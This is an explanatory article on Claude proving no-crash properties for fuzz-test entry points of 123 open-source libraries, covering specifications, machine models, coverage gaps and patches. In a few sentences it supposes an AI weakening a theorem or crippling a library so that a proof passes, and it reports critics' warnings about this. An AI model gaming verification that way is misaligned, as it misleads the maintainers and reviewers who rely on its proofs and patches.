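# The security properties Claude proved for 123 open-source libraries

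## What Anthropic and Theorem announced, and the ideas needed to read it

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and Theorem, which works on the mathematical verification of software, reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs use for a common job, such as unpacking a compressed file. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the small pieces of test code that automated tests use to pass input to a library. For each entry point, Claude proved that the program finishes normally on any input below 64 MB, without crashing, committing a detectable memory error or failing an assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). The work took a few weeks.

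Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the post that announced the result, gives a defensive motive for the work. It says that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software, that the usual defences no longer suffice, and that developers therefore need "ways to prove that code is free of bugs". Claude proved a much narrower property, since a program can run to its end without crashing and still give the wrong answer. The property also holds only within stated bounds, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists as the chosen entry points, the limit on input size and a modelled computer with a RISC-V processor and Linux.

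### Fuzz testing and OSS-Fuzz

The entry points come from fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on many semi-random inputs and checks for crashes. As *Binary Coverage the Wrong Way* (Charlie, 2026) explains, early fuzz tests were poor because the fuzzer's only feedback was whether an input had crashed the program, which gave it no measure of progress. Suppose a program starts by checking four bytes of its input against a fixed value and rejects any input that doesn't match. A random input passes that check about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the code behind it goes practically untested.

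A tool called American Fuzzy Lop improved fuzzing with coverage guidance. It compiles the program with extra code that records which parts of the program each run reaches. When an input reaches a part that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps that input and makes further variations on it, which lets it work deeper into the program. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* (2025), which draws on fuzz tests of about 1,000 projects over six years, gives the rule of thumb that a program that takes complex input and has never been fuzzed usually has at least one bug. In 2016, Google started OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. Anthropic and Theorem took their 123 libraries from it.

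Services of this size run trillions of tests, but there are far more possible inputs. There are about 18 quintillion eight-byte inputs alone, and a fuzzer that tried a trillion of them a day without repeats would need about 50,000 years to finish. For inputs near 64 MB, the number is roughly two to the power of half a billion. Coverage guidance helps a fuzzer choose among inputs, but a fuzzer can reach a line of code without testing it fully, because the same line can be safe for one value and unsafe for another.

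Fuzzing can also miss memory errors because many of them do not stop the program, which reads or writes somewhere it should not and carries on. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer (ASan), a compiler tool that adds checks so that many such errors stop the program at once. *Tips for more effective fuzz testing with AFL++* describes sanitizers as a kind of automatically inserted assertion and gives an example of an error they can miss. By default, ASan fills only the first 4 KiB of newly allocated memory with a recognisable pattern. If a program allocates more than that and measures the length of the text there before storing any, the measurement will almost certainly reach a stray zero beyond the pattern and stop, so the program does not crash and the tester sees a pass.

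For the 123 libraries, a proof can address one of the two weaknesses, the untried inputs. By itself, it does nothing about the other, errors that the chosen checks cannot detect, and the no-crash property defines failure the same way the fuzz tests do.

### Specification, proof and proof checker

Formal verification means specifying precisely what a program must or must never do, then proving mathematically that it complies. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) writes that a test checks selected inputs, while a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow.

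A small example shows how a finite argument can do that. Take a program that reads one byte, calls its value *n*, and copies the next *n* bytes of the input into a buffer with room for 200. A byte can hold any value from 0 to 255, so the copy overruns the buffer whenever *n* is above 200. Suppose the programmer adds a line that rejects such values. The proof that the program never writes outside the buffer now has two cases:

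- If *n* is above 200, the program stops before it copies anything.
- If *n* is 200 or less, the copy fills positions 0 to *n* − 1, and all of these lie inside the buffer.

These two cases cover every input, so the argument holds for all of them without anyone running the program. Real programs also contain loops, which may repeat any number of times depending on the input. A proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the first repetition and that each repetition keeps true. Such a statement is true after any number of repetitions.

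The example still has a fault, because the copy also reads *n* bytes from the input, which may be too short to supply them. Anyone who tries to prove that the program never reads outside its memory will get stuck here, since nothing in the code guarantees that those bytes exist. A proof attempt that gets stuck in this way has exposed a bug. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs during the work, all of which fuzz testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. This is fairly direct evidence that the inputs left untried by testing matter in practice.

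Formal verification involves a specification, a proof and a proof checker, which are easily confused. The specification states precisely what the program must or must not do. The proof is the argument that the program meets the specification, and the checker is a program that accepts or rejects that argument. zkSecurity, a firm that publishes research notes on cryptographic software, shows a specification and its proof for the Ethereum virtual machine's addition operation. The specification describes the result, a sum of 256-bit numbers, and the change to the machine's stack. The twenty lines of cryptic proof below it are there only for the checker. A person who wants to know what has been proved can read the specification and skip the proof.

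Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs about the 123 libraries. A proof assistant is a language for writing statements and proofs, together with the software that checks them. In Rocq, every statement corresponds to a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof of the statement is an expression that has that type. A small core program, the kernel, checks a proof by mechanically checking that the expression has the right type. If the kernel is sound, it will reject a faulty proof even if the software around it has faults or the person or AI that wrote the proof made a mistake.

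The drawback is that a proof must give the kernel every step, which makes it long. Anthropic explained, in its account of the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude wrote, that a proof in Lean, another proof assistant, must include even the obvious steps that human readers can skip. Wiles's original proof filled 129 pages, and Claude's version ran to 13 million lines. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the proofs for the 123 libraries at about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. These proofs are too long for anyone to read, but nobody needs to read them if the kernel is sound.

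People do have to read the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a checked proof to mean what it appears to mean. It consists of the specification, the checker and the machine model, which is a mathematical description of the computer the program runs on. The trusted base can be much smaller than the proof. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Google DeepMind project that verified parts of Signal's messaging library. The project's 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine model, or one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof.

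The kernel cannot check whether a specification is the one people wanted. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic's researchers could check this independently, because Lean's main mathematics library already contained a statement of the theorem. They confirmed that Claude had proved that exact statement. Most software has no such existing statement to compare against. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to the specification and the model. This seems right, and it explains why the origin of the 239 specifications matters more to a reader than the length of the proofs.

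### Why the proofs concern compiled code

A compiler translates source code, written in a language such as C, into instructions that a processor carries out. A proof about the source code applies to the running program only if the compiler preserved the code's meaning, and bugs in compilers sometimes change it.

Even a compiler without bugs can remove a safeguard that the source code contains. The C language assigns no meaning to some operations, such as adding 1 to a signed integer that already holds its largest value. A programmer might try to catch this overflow with a check like "if *x* + 1 is less than *x*, stop". But the compiler may assume that the overflow never happens, which makes the condition always false, so it can delete the check. Someone who verified the source code assuming that overflow has a defined result would then rely on a check that is missing from the machine code.

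*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz testing a verified implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, supporting code that the program depended on but the proof did not cover.

A proof about the finished binary, the file of machine instructions, avoids much of this. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a separate project that works on binaries for two reasons. The trusted base is smaller, partly because it no longer includes the compiler, and the same method works for programs from many compilers and languages, including handwritten machine code. OpenNET adds that nobody has to rewrite existing code in a language designed for verification.

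zkSecurity describes another route, which is to verify C source code and then compile it into correct RISC-V code with CompCert, a C compiler that comes with its own proof of correctness. This works for C programs whose developers are willing to use CompCert, but it helps less with a large and mixed collection of existing libraries.

Verifying the binary has its own drawbacks. Machine code has lost most of the structure that makes source code readable, such as named variables and types, and the proof has to reconstruct whatever parts of it are needed. The result also applies only to the particular binary that was verified. Anthropic and Theorem verified code compiled for RISC-V. Leip points out that the x86 instruction set is much more widely used and notably harder to model. Applying the result to an x86 build of the same library would require trusting a compiler again.

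### What such proofs used to cost

The usual example of how much work verification used to take is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small innermost part of an operating system. Its developers spent about two person-years writing it and about twenty verifying it. The 2009 proof was about 200,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

The seL4 proof is only roughly comparable to Claude's work. The seL4 team proved functional correctness, meaning that the program does what its specification requires. This is a much stronger property than not crashing, and proving it would probably take more work. However, the 2009 proof was about C source and assumed that the compiler was correct. Even if a no-crash proof had taken a tenth as much work per library, 123 libraries would have required about 246 person-years, and no one was going to put that much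 work into code that volunteers maintain and give away.

Before anyone could start on a proof, somebody who understood the program also had to write its specification, and for most libraries nobody had. This step still takes human effort. Chaudhuri and colleagues used an AI agent to write the specifications for Signal's library, but people guided it, and the properties were deep and particular to that library, such as keeping past messages secret after an attacker has stolen a key. Anthropic and Theorem settled for a shallower property that could be much the same for every library. The OSS-Fuzz projects already had test code that called each library on an arbitrary input, with the understanding that the call should never crash.

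## How fuzz tests were turned into specifications

The fuzz tests were based on the expectation that no input should crash the library, but nobody had stated this precisely for all inputs to a particular program. Anthropic and Theorem used the same procedure to write that statement for every library. *Pre-QED* (2026), a paper about the limits of this approach, calls the project OSS-Verify.

### From test code to a checked proof

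The procedure starts with an existing entry point, which in C and C++ is a function always named `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput`. It receives the address and length of a block of bytes. The typical example in HelpMeTest's *OSS-Fuzz Integration Guide* creates a parser, gives it the bytes and returns zero. It does not specify what the parser should produce. Such functions are usually in the library's own repository, and OSS-Fuzz keeps a build script for each project, so somebody had already worked out how to compile each test with its library.

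The second step is to compile the entry point and the library into one statically linked RISC-V program. Static linking copies all the code the program needs into a single file, including the parts of the C standard library that it calls, so nothing outside the file can change what the program does. Like OSS-Fuzz, OSS-Verify builds C and C++ code with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan). UBSan adds checks for operations that C leaves undefined, such as the signed overflow described earlier.

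The sanitizers make the third step, stating the theorem, much easier. A theorem about memory errors would normally have to describe every buffer in the program and when each one is valid. But the instrumented binary stops with an error report when a check fails, so the theorem only has to describe how the program ends. OpenNET reports that the fuzz tests were converted to specifications automatically.

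A Claude agent then writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it against the theorem. If the program has a bug that some allowed input can trigger, the theorem is false and no proof exists. EconoTimes reports that Claude also patched the bugs it found. A patched library compiles to a different binary, so the later proof is about the patched code.

| Part | Who supplied it | What could catch a mistake in it |
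|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The library's maintainers or contributors | People reading it |
| No-crash property and machine model | Anthropic and Theorem | People reading them, and tests against real machines |
| Theorem for each entry point | An automatic conversion | People checking the conversion |
| Proof | Claude | Rocq's kernel |
| Patch to a library | Claude | The kernel for crashes, and the maintainers for everything else |

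The patches need more care than the proofs, because a proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that the program still works. If Claude had fixed an overflow in an image decoder by making the decoder reject every image, the kernel would still accept the proof, although the library would be useless. Nothing suggests that Claude did this, but to check, someone has to review each patch or run the library's ordinary tests on it.

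According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, the specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, and previously unpublished trusted components. The proofs are therefore about the maintainers' own code rather than patched versions of it.

### The theorem in symbols

The theorem has the same form for all 239 entry points. Let *P* be the compiled program, *B* the set of all finite byte strings, |*x*| the length of *x* in bytes, and *N* the input bound. Then:

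∀ *x* ∈ *B*: |*x*| < *N* ⟹ ∀ *r* ∈ Runs(*P*, *x*): *r* is finite and last(*r*) ∈ *A*

In words, for every byte string shorter than the bound, every run of the program in the machine model ends in an allowed final state. The parts are as follows:

- *P* is one particular file of machine instructions, which contains the library, the entry point and the sanitizers' checks.
- *x* is the input. The theorem places no condition on it except its length, so an XML parser's theorem covers random bytes as well as XML.
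- A run *r* is a sequence of machine states. Each state records the contents of memory and of the processor's registers, including the position of the next instruction. In the first state, *P* is loaded and *x* is ready as its input. Every later state follows from the one before by a step that the machine model allows.
- Runs(*P*, *x*) is the set of all such runs that cannot continue any further, together with any that go on forever. If the model leaves something open, such as the operating system's reply to a request, one input can have several runs, and the theorem covers all of them.
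- *A* is the set of allowed final states, in which the program has exited normally. A sanitizer report, a failed assertion or a crash leads to a final state outside *A*.

The condition that *r* is finite rules out endless loops. EconoTimes describes the property as the program exiting normally, which a program in an endless loop never does.

A standard way to prove a theorem of this kind is to find a set of states *I* and a measure *m*, which gives each state in *I* a whole number that is zero or more. Two facts are then enough:

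1. The first state of every run is in *I*.
2. From any state in *I* that is not in *A*, the program can take another step, and every possible next state is also in *I* and has a smaller measure.

A whole number cannot decrease forever without going below zero, so every run must stop. The second fact guarantees another step from anywhere outside *A*, so every run ends in *A*.

The set *I* is like a loop invariant, but for the whole program. It is hard to find because it has to describe what is in memory at every instruction the program can reach, in enough detail to show that the next instruction is safe. However, neither *I* nor *m* appears in the theorem, so Claude can choose them freely and a reader can ignore them.

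### The input bound

EconoTimes gives the bound as "under 64 MB" and OpenNET as up to 64 MB, but neither gives an exact number of bytes. "MB" can mean a million bytes, which makes *N* 64,000,000, or 2²⁰ bytes (properly a mebibyte, or MiB), which makes *N* 67,108,864, about 5% larger. Readers can safely rely on the smaller figure, since a proof for every input below 67,108,864 bytes also covers every input below 64,000,000.

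Either way, the bound is far above what fuzzers usually try. libFuzzer, which the standard entry point was designed for, by default generates inputs of at most 4,096 bytes when it has no samples to learn from. Larger samples raise that limit to at most 1 MiB, which is also AFL++'s default. These limits let a fuzzer run the program more often, because long inputs slow it down, but they also make it miss bugs that only appear in longer inputs. *Pre-QED* notes that some of the defects found by OSS-Verify need inputs of tens of megabytes.

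The proofs need a bound on input size because a large enough input would not fit in the modelled computer's fixed memory. The 64 MB bound leaves out one familiar kind of bug. Many C programs keep lengths in a signed 32-bit integer, which holds values up to 2,147,483,647. A program that counts input bytes this way goes wrong only when the input passes 2 GB, so the theorem can be true of a program with this bug. The bound does include a related bug, in which a library reserves 34 bytes of memory for every byte of input and computes the total in the same kind of integer. An input just under 64 MB is enough to overflow that integer.

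Some fuzz tests also lower the bound in practice by returning immediately when the input is longer than a few kilobytes, to keep fuzzing fast. The theorem for such a test still covers inputs of up to 64 MB, but for most of those lengths it only establishes that the test returns without calling the library.

### An example: cJSON

cJSON is a small C library that reads and writes JSON, a text format that many programs use to exchange data. The fuzz test for its parser, which cJSON's developers keep in the library's repository, works like this:

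1. It returns immediately if the input has four bytes or fewer, if the last byte is not zero, or if any of the first four bytes is something other than the character 0 or 1.
2. It uses the first four characters as switches for options, such as whether to print the result with indentation.
3. It passes the rest of the input to the parser, and returns if the parser rejects the text.
4. If the parser accepts the text, the test converts the parsed data back into text, removes the unnecessary spaces from a copy of the input if the first switch is on, and frees the memory that held the data.

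The theorem for this test is that the program built from it exits normally on every input below the bound, whether or not the input is valid JSON. The theorem would also be true of a version of cJSON that read every number as zero, because the test doesn't compare the result with anything.

The first step of the test rejects nearly all inputs. Each of the first four bytes has two acceptable values out of 256 and the last byte has one, so about one random input in 69 billion reaches the parser. The rejected inputs add very little work to the proof because they fall under a few simple cases. The remaining inputs are still far too numerous to test, and the difficult part of the proof deals with them.

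The check on the last byte matters more, because without it the theorem would be false. By convention, text in C ends with a zero byte, and the cJSON function that the test calls finds the length of its text by reading forward until it reaches one. If the input contained no zero byte, the function would read past the end, and AddressSanitizer would stop the program. The test rejects any input that doesn't end in a zero byte, so the proof can use the fact that the search always stops within the input.

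That one line of test code therefore acts as a precondition, a requirement callers must meet for the guarantee to apply. The proof does not cover an application that passes cJSON text without the final zero. This is reasonable, since cJSON's function is meant for text that ends in zero, but a reader would learn of the requirement only from the test code or the library's documentation.

The argument also depends on cJSON's limit on nesting. JSON lists can contain other lists, and each opening bracket makes the parser call itself to read what is inside. An input near 64 MB could consist of tens of millions of opening brackets. If the parser followed all of them, it would run out of stack, the memory that holds the details of unfinished function calls. To prevent this, cJSON counts the levels of nesting and, by default, stops at 1,000. Given the invariant that the count never exceeds 1,000,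 it is enough to prove that the stack has room for that many levels.

Arguments of this kind are short on paper, but the example has about 630,000 lines of proof for 391 lines of C, or about 1,600 lines of proof per line of C. Only about a tenth of the proof is about cJSON, and that part comes to about 160 lines per line of C. Much of that length comes from working with machine code. A single line of C can become many instructions, and the proof has to account for the effect of each one on memory and registers. OpenNET's figures for a typical program come to about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

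The other nine tenths are there largely because the proof covers a complete program. cJSON gets memory from the C library and uses the library's `strtod` function to convert numbers from text into the processor's own format. A proof about cJSON's source code could assume that these functions work. But a statically linked binary includes their instructions, and a mistake in them would crash the program just as a mistake in cJSON would. Leip describes a similar proof for x86 that covers a whole Linux process, including its use of glibc, the usual C library on Linux. That project aims to make its work on glibc reusable, which makes sense if every later program contains the same code.

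If Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for 239 entry points across all the libraries, the average is about 750,000 lines per entry point, not much more than for this small parser. Even a simple program probably needs a long proof, so the length of a proof is a poor guide to how complicated the library is.

### Why every library got the same property

A specification written for one library can describe what that library is for. Ten AI agents wrote both the program and the proofs for lean-zip, the verified zlib implementation. *log who watches the watchers* quotes one of its main theorems, that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. This is a much more useful guarantee than not crashing, but it makes sense only for a compression library, and somebody has to know that users need it.

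Less tidy software requires more of these choices. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether the aim is memory safety, first-in-first-out order or a guarantee that at least one part of the program can always make progress. They also have to decide whether requests for memory can fail and whether code the queue calls may call the queue again. A team would have to answer similar questions for each of the 123 libraries, often without anyone who knew the code well to help.

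*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) gives an idea of how long that takes even with AI. It describes how Claude Opus 5.5 is rewriting the functions of CPython, the standard program for running Python code, in Lean. Each function needs its own Lean copy and its own theorems, and a second agent reviews the result. So far 4,071 functions have passed the review, and the finished work covers 16% of CPython.

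The no-crash property avoids most of this, because people can agree that an image decoder should not write outside its memory without a maintainer explaining what the decoder is for. The fuzz tests also showed how a program should call the library, which the property does not specify. Most libraries offer many functions, and some crash if the caller uses them wrongly, for instance by passing text without a final zero. A prover that called these functions in arbitrary ways would find many "bugs" that the maintainers would rightly dismiss. The maintainers had already picked calls that ought to be safe for any input when they wrote the fuzz tests.

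Some of the choices that Tolmach and Klaus list remain, but Anthropic and Theorem could make them once for all the libraries. For example, whether a request for memory can fail depends on the machine model and its fixed amount of memory. This also makes the result easier to review, because a sceptical reader can study the general property and the machine model once, then read the test code for each library they care about. cJSON's test is a few dozen lines long.

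The property does not cover most of what makes each library valuable. This may be acceptable for a library that reads untrusted files, because a memory error there can let an attacker take over the program. It is less acceptable for a cryptographic library, which can run without errors and still leak a secret.

### Is a borrowed test a good specification?

In September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus of the verification company Runtime Verification argued that a checked proof is only as good as its model and specification. They were writing about another Claude project, in which Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to describe the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. The descriptions were to be in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing system designs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed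 bugs.

Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but they object to the conclusion that the code is now correct. When the same AI writes the model of the program, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, the kernel can accept a proof that shows very little about the real code.

The problem has two parts. The first is that the formal model may not match the code. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method that lets several servers agree on a shared record. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored almost 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

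OSS-Verify largely avoids this problem because the theorem refers to the binary itself, not to a description of the library written by Claude. The proofs still rely on a model of the processor and operating system to connect them to a real computer, and a mistake in that model could affect all 239 proofs. But because the proofs share the model, correcting it would help them all. Tolmach and Klaus make the same point in favour of mechanical translation over AI translation, since fixing one faulty rule fixes every program that depends on it.

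The CPython project that Andrews and Zhang describe shows how much work it takes to close this gap when an AI does write a copy. Each copy must give the same results as real Python on tens of thousands of test inputs before work on its proofs begins. Even a good copy can leave assumptions that still need to be proved. One of the C functions computes the length of a range of numbers and contains an assertion that the step between the numbers is not zero. In the Lean copy, every proof about the function assumes this. Under the no-crash property, a failed assertion counts as a failure, so Claude would have to show that no input leads to a step of zero.

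The second part of the objection is that the specification may not match what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus take an example from FaithformBench, a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal statements. In it, researchers gave one such system a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The system translated the step but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable.

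The no-crash theorem cannot go wrong in quite this way, because its only premise is that the input is shorter than the bound, which is true of the empty input and a huge number of others. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an AI with an incentive to finish a proof may weaken the statement until it can prove it. Claude cannot propose a weaker statement, because the conversion from the fuzz test fixes it. Chaudhuri and colleagues get similar protection by accepting a proof about Signal's library only if Lean's kernel checks it against a specification that has already been approved. The only way left for Claude to make its task easier in OSS-Verify is to change the program, which is another reason to examine the patches closely.

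Borrowing also helps because the tests were written before the proofs. The people who wrote them were trying to crash the libraries and had no reason to choose calls that would be easy to verify.

A good fuzz test does not always make a good specification. People write fuzz tests to find bugs quickly and can leave out anything that gets in the way. Skipping a feature has little effect on a fuzz test beyond finding fewer bugs, but if the same test becomes a specification, the guarantee does not cover that feature, and nothing in the proof indicates the omission. Tolmach and Klaus list this among the ways a theorem can be true but useless, as when a condition holds only because the program never reaches the interesting case.

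*Pre-QED* makes this criticism of OSS-Verify. It shows that a proof based on a fuzz test covers only one way of using the library, so the library can still have bugs even when the proof holds. For example, a parser might accept a document in several pieces, while the fuzz test always supplies the whole document at once. If the parser mishandles a word that is split between two pieces, no input to that test can expose the mistake. The proof would be valid, but an application that reads documents from a network in pieces could still crash.

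This criticism seems correct, and more proof effort would not answer it, because the theorem doesn't cover the missing cases. Someone has to write entry points that use the library in more ways. *Pre-QED* describes a procedure for generating them, and reports applying it to 29 libraries and then checking the results by hand.

The borrowed tests therefore make it hard for Claude to prove something about the wrong program or to choose a convenient property, but they leave open whether the tests use the library as real applications do. The label "formally verified" hides this limitation, and Keles (2026) complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people use it to mean many different things. For cJSON, it would mean that the parser and the other functions the test calls do not crash when given text that ends in a zero byte, within the bound and the machine model. A developer whose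 program calls cJSON differently would need a different entry point and a new proof.

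## Which libraries and entry points were covered

The 239 entry points belong to 123 libraries, an average of just under two each. At least seven of the libraries have only one, because two for every library would require 246.

All the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, so Google's rules for admitting projects shaped the set. OSS-Fuzz accepts established projects with "a critical impact on infrastructure and user security", according to the rules quoted in *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic's page for a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. When a project applies, Google considers how exposed it is to remote attacks and how many users and other projects depend on it. These criteria favour widely used code that reads untrusted data, where a memory error can do the most harm. The 123 libraries are roughly a tenth of the more than one thousand projects in OSS-Fuzz.

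### How many entry points Claude tried

Anthropic is also publishing specifications for some entry points that Claude could not prove, so Claude tried more than 239. Neither EconoTimes nor OpenNET gives the total number of attempts or explains how Anthropic and Theorem picked the candidates.

The missing total of entry points tried matters for predicting what Claude could do with other software. If Claude tried 300 and succeeded with 239, it could probably handle most of what OSS-Fuzz tests. If it tried 2,000, it succeeded with about one in eight and can't yet handle most libraries.

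The successes probably lean towards smaller and simpler programs, because a program with more instructions needs a longer proof and the project took only a few weeks. The machine model also allows only one thread (one sequence of instructions running at a time), so it cannot represent a fuzz test that starts several threads.

A proof attempt can fail because the program still has a bug that makes the theorem false, or because the theorem is true but Claude did not find a proof. The specification looks the same in both cases, so an unproved entry point is not necessarily unsafe.

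### Which libraries reports name

Reports on the project name six libraries, but naming a library is not the same as confirming a proof about it.

| Library | What it does | What the reports establish |
|---|---|---|
| cJSON | Reads and writes JSON | Claude proved an entry point |
| cpp-httplib | Lets programs act as web clients and servers | Claude proved an entry point |
| libexpat | Reads XML | Claude found a buffer overflow |
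| libcups | Connects programs to CUPS, the usual printing system on Linux | A mention, not a confirmed proof |
| FreeRDP | Displays and controls the desktop of a remote computer | A mention, not a confirmed proof |
| libzmq | Passes messages between programs | A mention, not a confirmed proof |

OpenNET reports that Claude found a bug in libexpat (CVE-2026-56132). Claude may have gone on to prove security properties of a repaired version, but finding the bug does not establish that.

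The table contains no compression library. OpenNET reports that Claude proved something about the Linux kernel's zlib code, but that was separate work with a stronger specification and isn't counted among the 123 libraries.

These libraries differ greatly in size. cJSON is a single source file of about 3,000 lines, while FreeRDP has several hundred thousand lines and handles graphics, sound, printing and file sharing. A proof about one entry point would cover a much smaller share of FreeRDP than of cJSON, but each counts as one of the 123 libraries.

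### Why an entry point is not a whole library

The theorem for an entry point covers the code that the test can reach. If the test never calls a function, directly or through other functions, that function could contain any bug and the theorem would still be true. Static linking may even leave such a function out of the program.

Reachable code is also proved safe only in the situations that the test creates, where a situation includes the arguments passed to the library and the contents of memory at the time of the call. An application gets the same protection only if all of its calls come from those situations, or from ones that differ only in ways that don't affect the library.

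*S* leaves out much of even a small library like cJSON. cJSON has 78 public functions, and its fuzz test calls six of them. The gap is a little narrower than that count implies, because some of the other functions are thin wrappers around the same code. But the test never calls the functions that insert, replace or remove items, and many applications use those.

Having several entry points helps, though less than the number may suggest. The developers of libexpat keep two similar fuzz tests in its repository, which work as follows whether or not Claude proved them:

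- One test passes an XML document to the parser with the function `XML_Parse`.
- The other asks the parser for a block of memory, copies the document into it and calls `XML_ParseBuffer`.

The build script compiles each of two short tests once for each of six character encodings, the schemes that represent letters as bytes. This produces twelve programs, and OSS-Verify's method could produce a theorem for each.

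If Claude proved all twelve theorems, they would cover any document up to a size limit, in six encodings and passed in either of two ways. They would not cover namespaces, a feature of XML that distinguishes tags with the same name from different sources. An application turns on libexpat's namespace support by creating the parser with `XML_ParserCreateNS`. Both tests create it with a different function, so the namespace code never runs, and all twelve theorems would still be true if that code had a buffer overflow.

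Even together, the theorems would not cover an application that uses both methods on one document, such as by passing the first half with `XML_Parse` and the second half with `XML_ParseBuffer`. Each theorem covers only complete runs of one test, and neither test combines the methods this way. Covering this case would require a third test.

OSS-Fuzz's coverage reports show which lines of code each project's tests have reached, so a reader can use them to start estimating how much of a library a theorem covers. If Claude proved an entry point without changing the code, the theorem covers all of these lines and any others that the test could reach with an input no fuzzer has tried. The lines missing from the report need closer study, since some are unreachable and others are just hard to reach.

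Claude proved a no-crash property for 239 tests of 123 libraries, so "123 libraries verified" is an overstatement. Smith uses similar wording in the headline of an article for DevOps.com, but the article's summary is closer, saying that Claude proved security properties "in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries".

### Proofs about patched code

When Claude had patched a bug, it proved the theorem about the patched code, so many of the theorems are probably about code that nobody was using at the time.

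The proofs that Anthropic is publishing for unchanged code reportedly cover 60 entry points in 25 libraries. If those are all the entry points that needed no changes, Claude changed the code for the other 179, or three quarters of the total. It may have made some of the changes for reasons other than fixing bugs, such as making a program fit the machine model. But OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs, which suggests that many of the changes were bug fixes.

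Neither OpenNET nor EconoTimes gives an exact number of bugs. "Hundreds" means at least about two hundred, which is more than one per entry point on average, since there were 179. The comparison is rough because one bug can affect several entry points of the same library, and some of the bugs may be in programs that Claude never managed to prove. OpenNET reports that the bugs included logic errors as well as buffer overflows, so the total is not a count of security vulnerabilities.

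For someone who uses one of these libraries, the meaning of the proof depends on what has happened to the patch:

- If Claude changed nothing, the theorem holds for the version that Claude examined.
- If Claude fixed a bug and the maintainers have released the same fix, the theorem is good evidence about the new release. It is a proof about that release only if the release compiles to the same program.
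- If Claude fixed a bug and the maintainers have not released a fix, the current release still has the bug. For that release, the work has shown that the no-crash statement is false.

In the last case, a user would be wrong to feel reassured by seeing the library on the list of 123, because the proof covers the patched program and the user doesn't benefit until the patch arrives. The proof is still useful to the maintainers, because it shows that the patched program has no other bug of this kind that the test can reach.

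Proofs go out of date even for code that hasn't changed, because libraries are updated often and a small edit can move thousands of instructions to new addresses. The old theorem is still true of the old program, but the next release needs a new one. Claude could probably reuse much of the earlier argument, especially for code from the C library, but the kernel would have to check the new proof.

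Chaudhuri and colleagues avoided the problem of patches in their later project on Signal's messaging library by proving properties of the unmodified code. This is easier for one carefully maintained library than for 123 of varying quality, and it only works if the code has no bugs that violate the specification. If a library has such a bug, the only honest choices are to patch it, prove something weaker or report a failure. Patching does the most good, as long as anyone describing the result says which version was verified.

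### Whether the fixes have reached maintainers

At least one of the bugs, the overflow in libexpat, is public. It has a CVE number, which software distributors use to track a vulnerability, and OpenNET links to its entry in Debian's security tracker. There is no public total for the rest, but Anthropic's figures for all of its bug-finding give an idea of how slowly bugs can be fixed.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that its models found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months. People had reviewed only about 6,000 of them by 8 October. Anthropic normally has people review a report before sending it, to spare maintainers false alarms, and says this review is the bottleneck.

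The next delay comes after the report is sent. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard for tracking its reports showed 5,087 vulnerabilities disclosed to 680 projects. Anthropic knew that 629 of them, about one in eight, had been fixed. The true share may be higher, since maintainers can fix a bug without telling Anthropic. Many of the reports were also probably recent. Still, if the bugs from OSS-Verify follow the same pattern, most of the affected libraries were unpatched in early November.

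These bugs may be resolved faster because each one comes with a proposed fix, and Claude has proved that many of the fixed programs are free of similar crashes. When Claude also has an input that triggers the bug, a reviewer can run the program on it and see the crash, which takes much less time than judging a written description. The maintainers still have to check that the patch doesn't break anything else, and many of them are volunteers with other reports to read.

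Anthropic has tried to remove its share of the delay with OSS Scanner, which sends reports to maintainers without human review. Projects must sign up, and Anthropic recommends it for those that already keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities. It is therefore less useful for the projects most likely to be slow with fixes.

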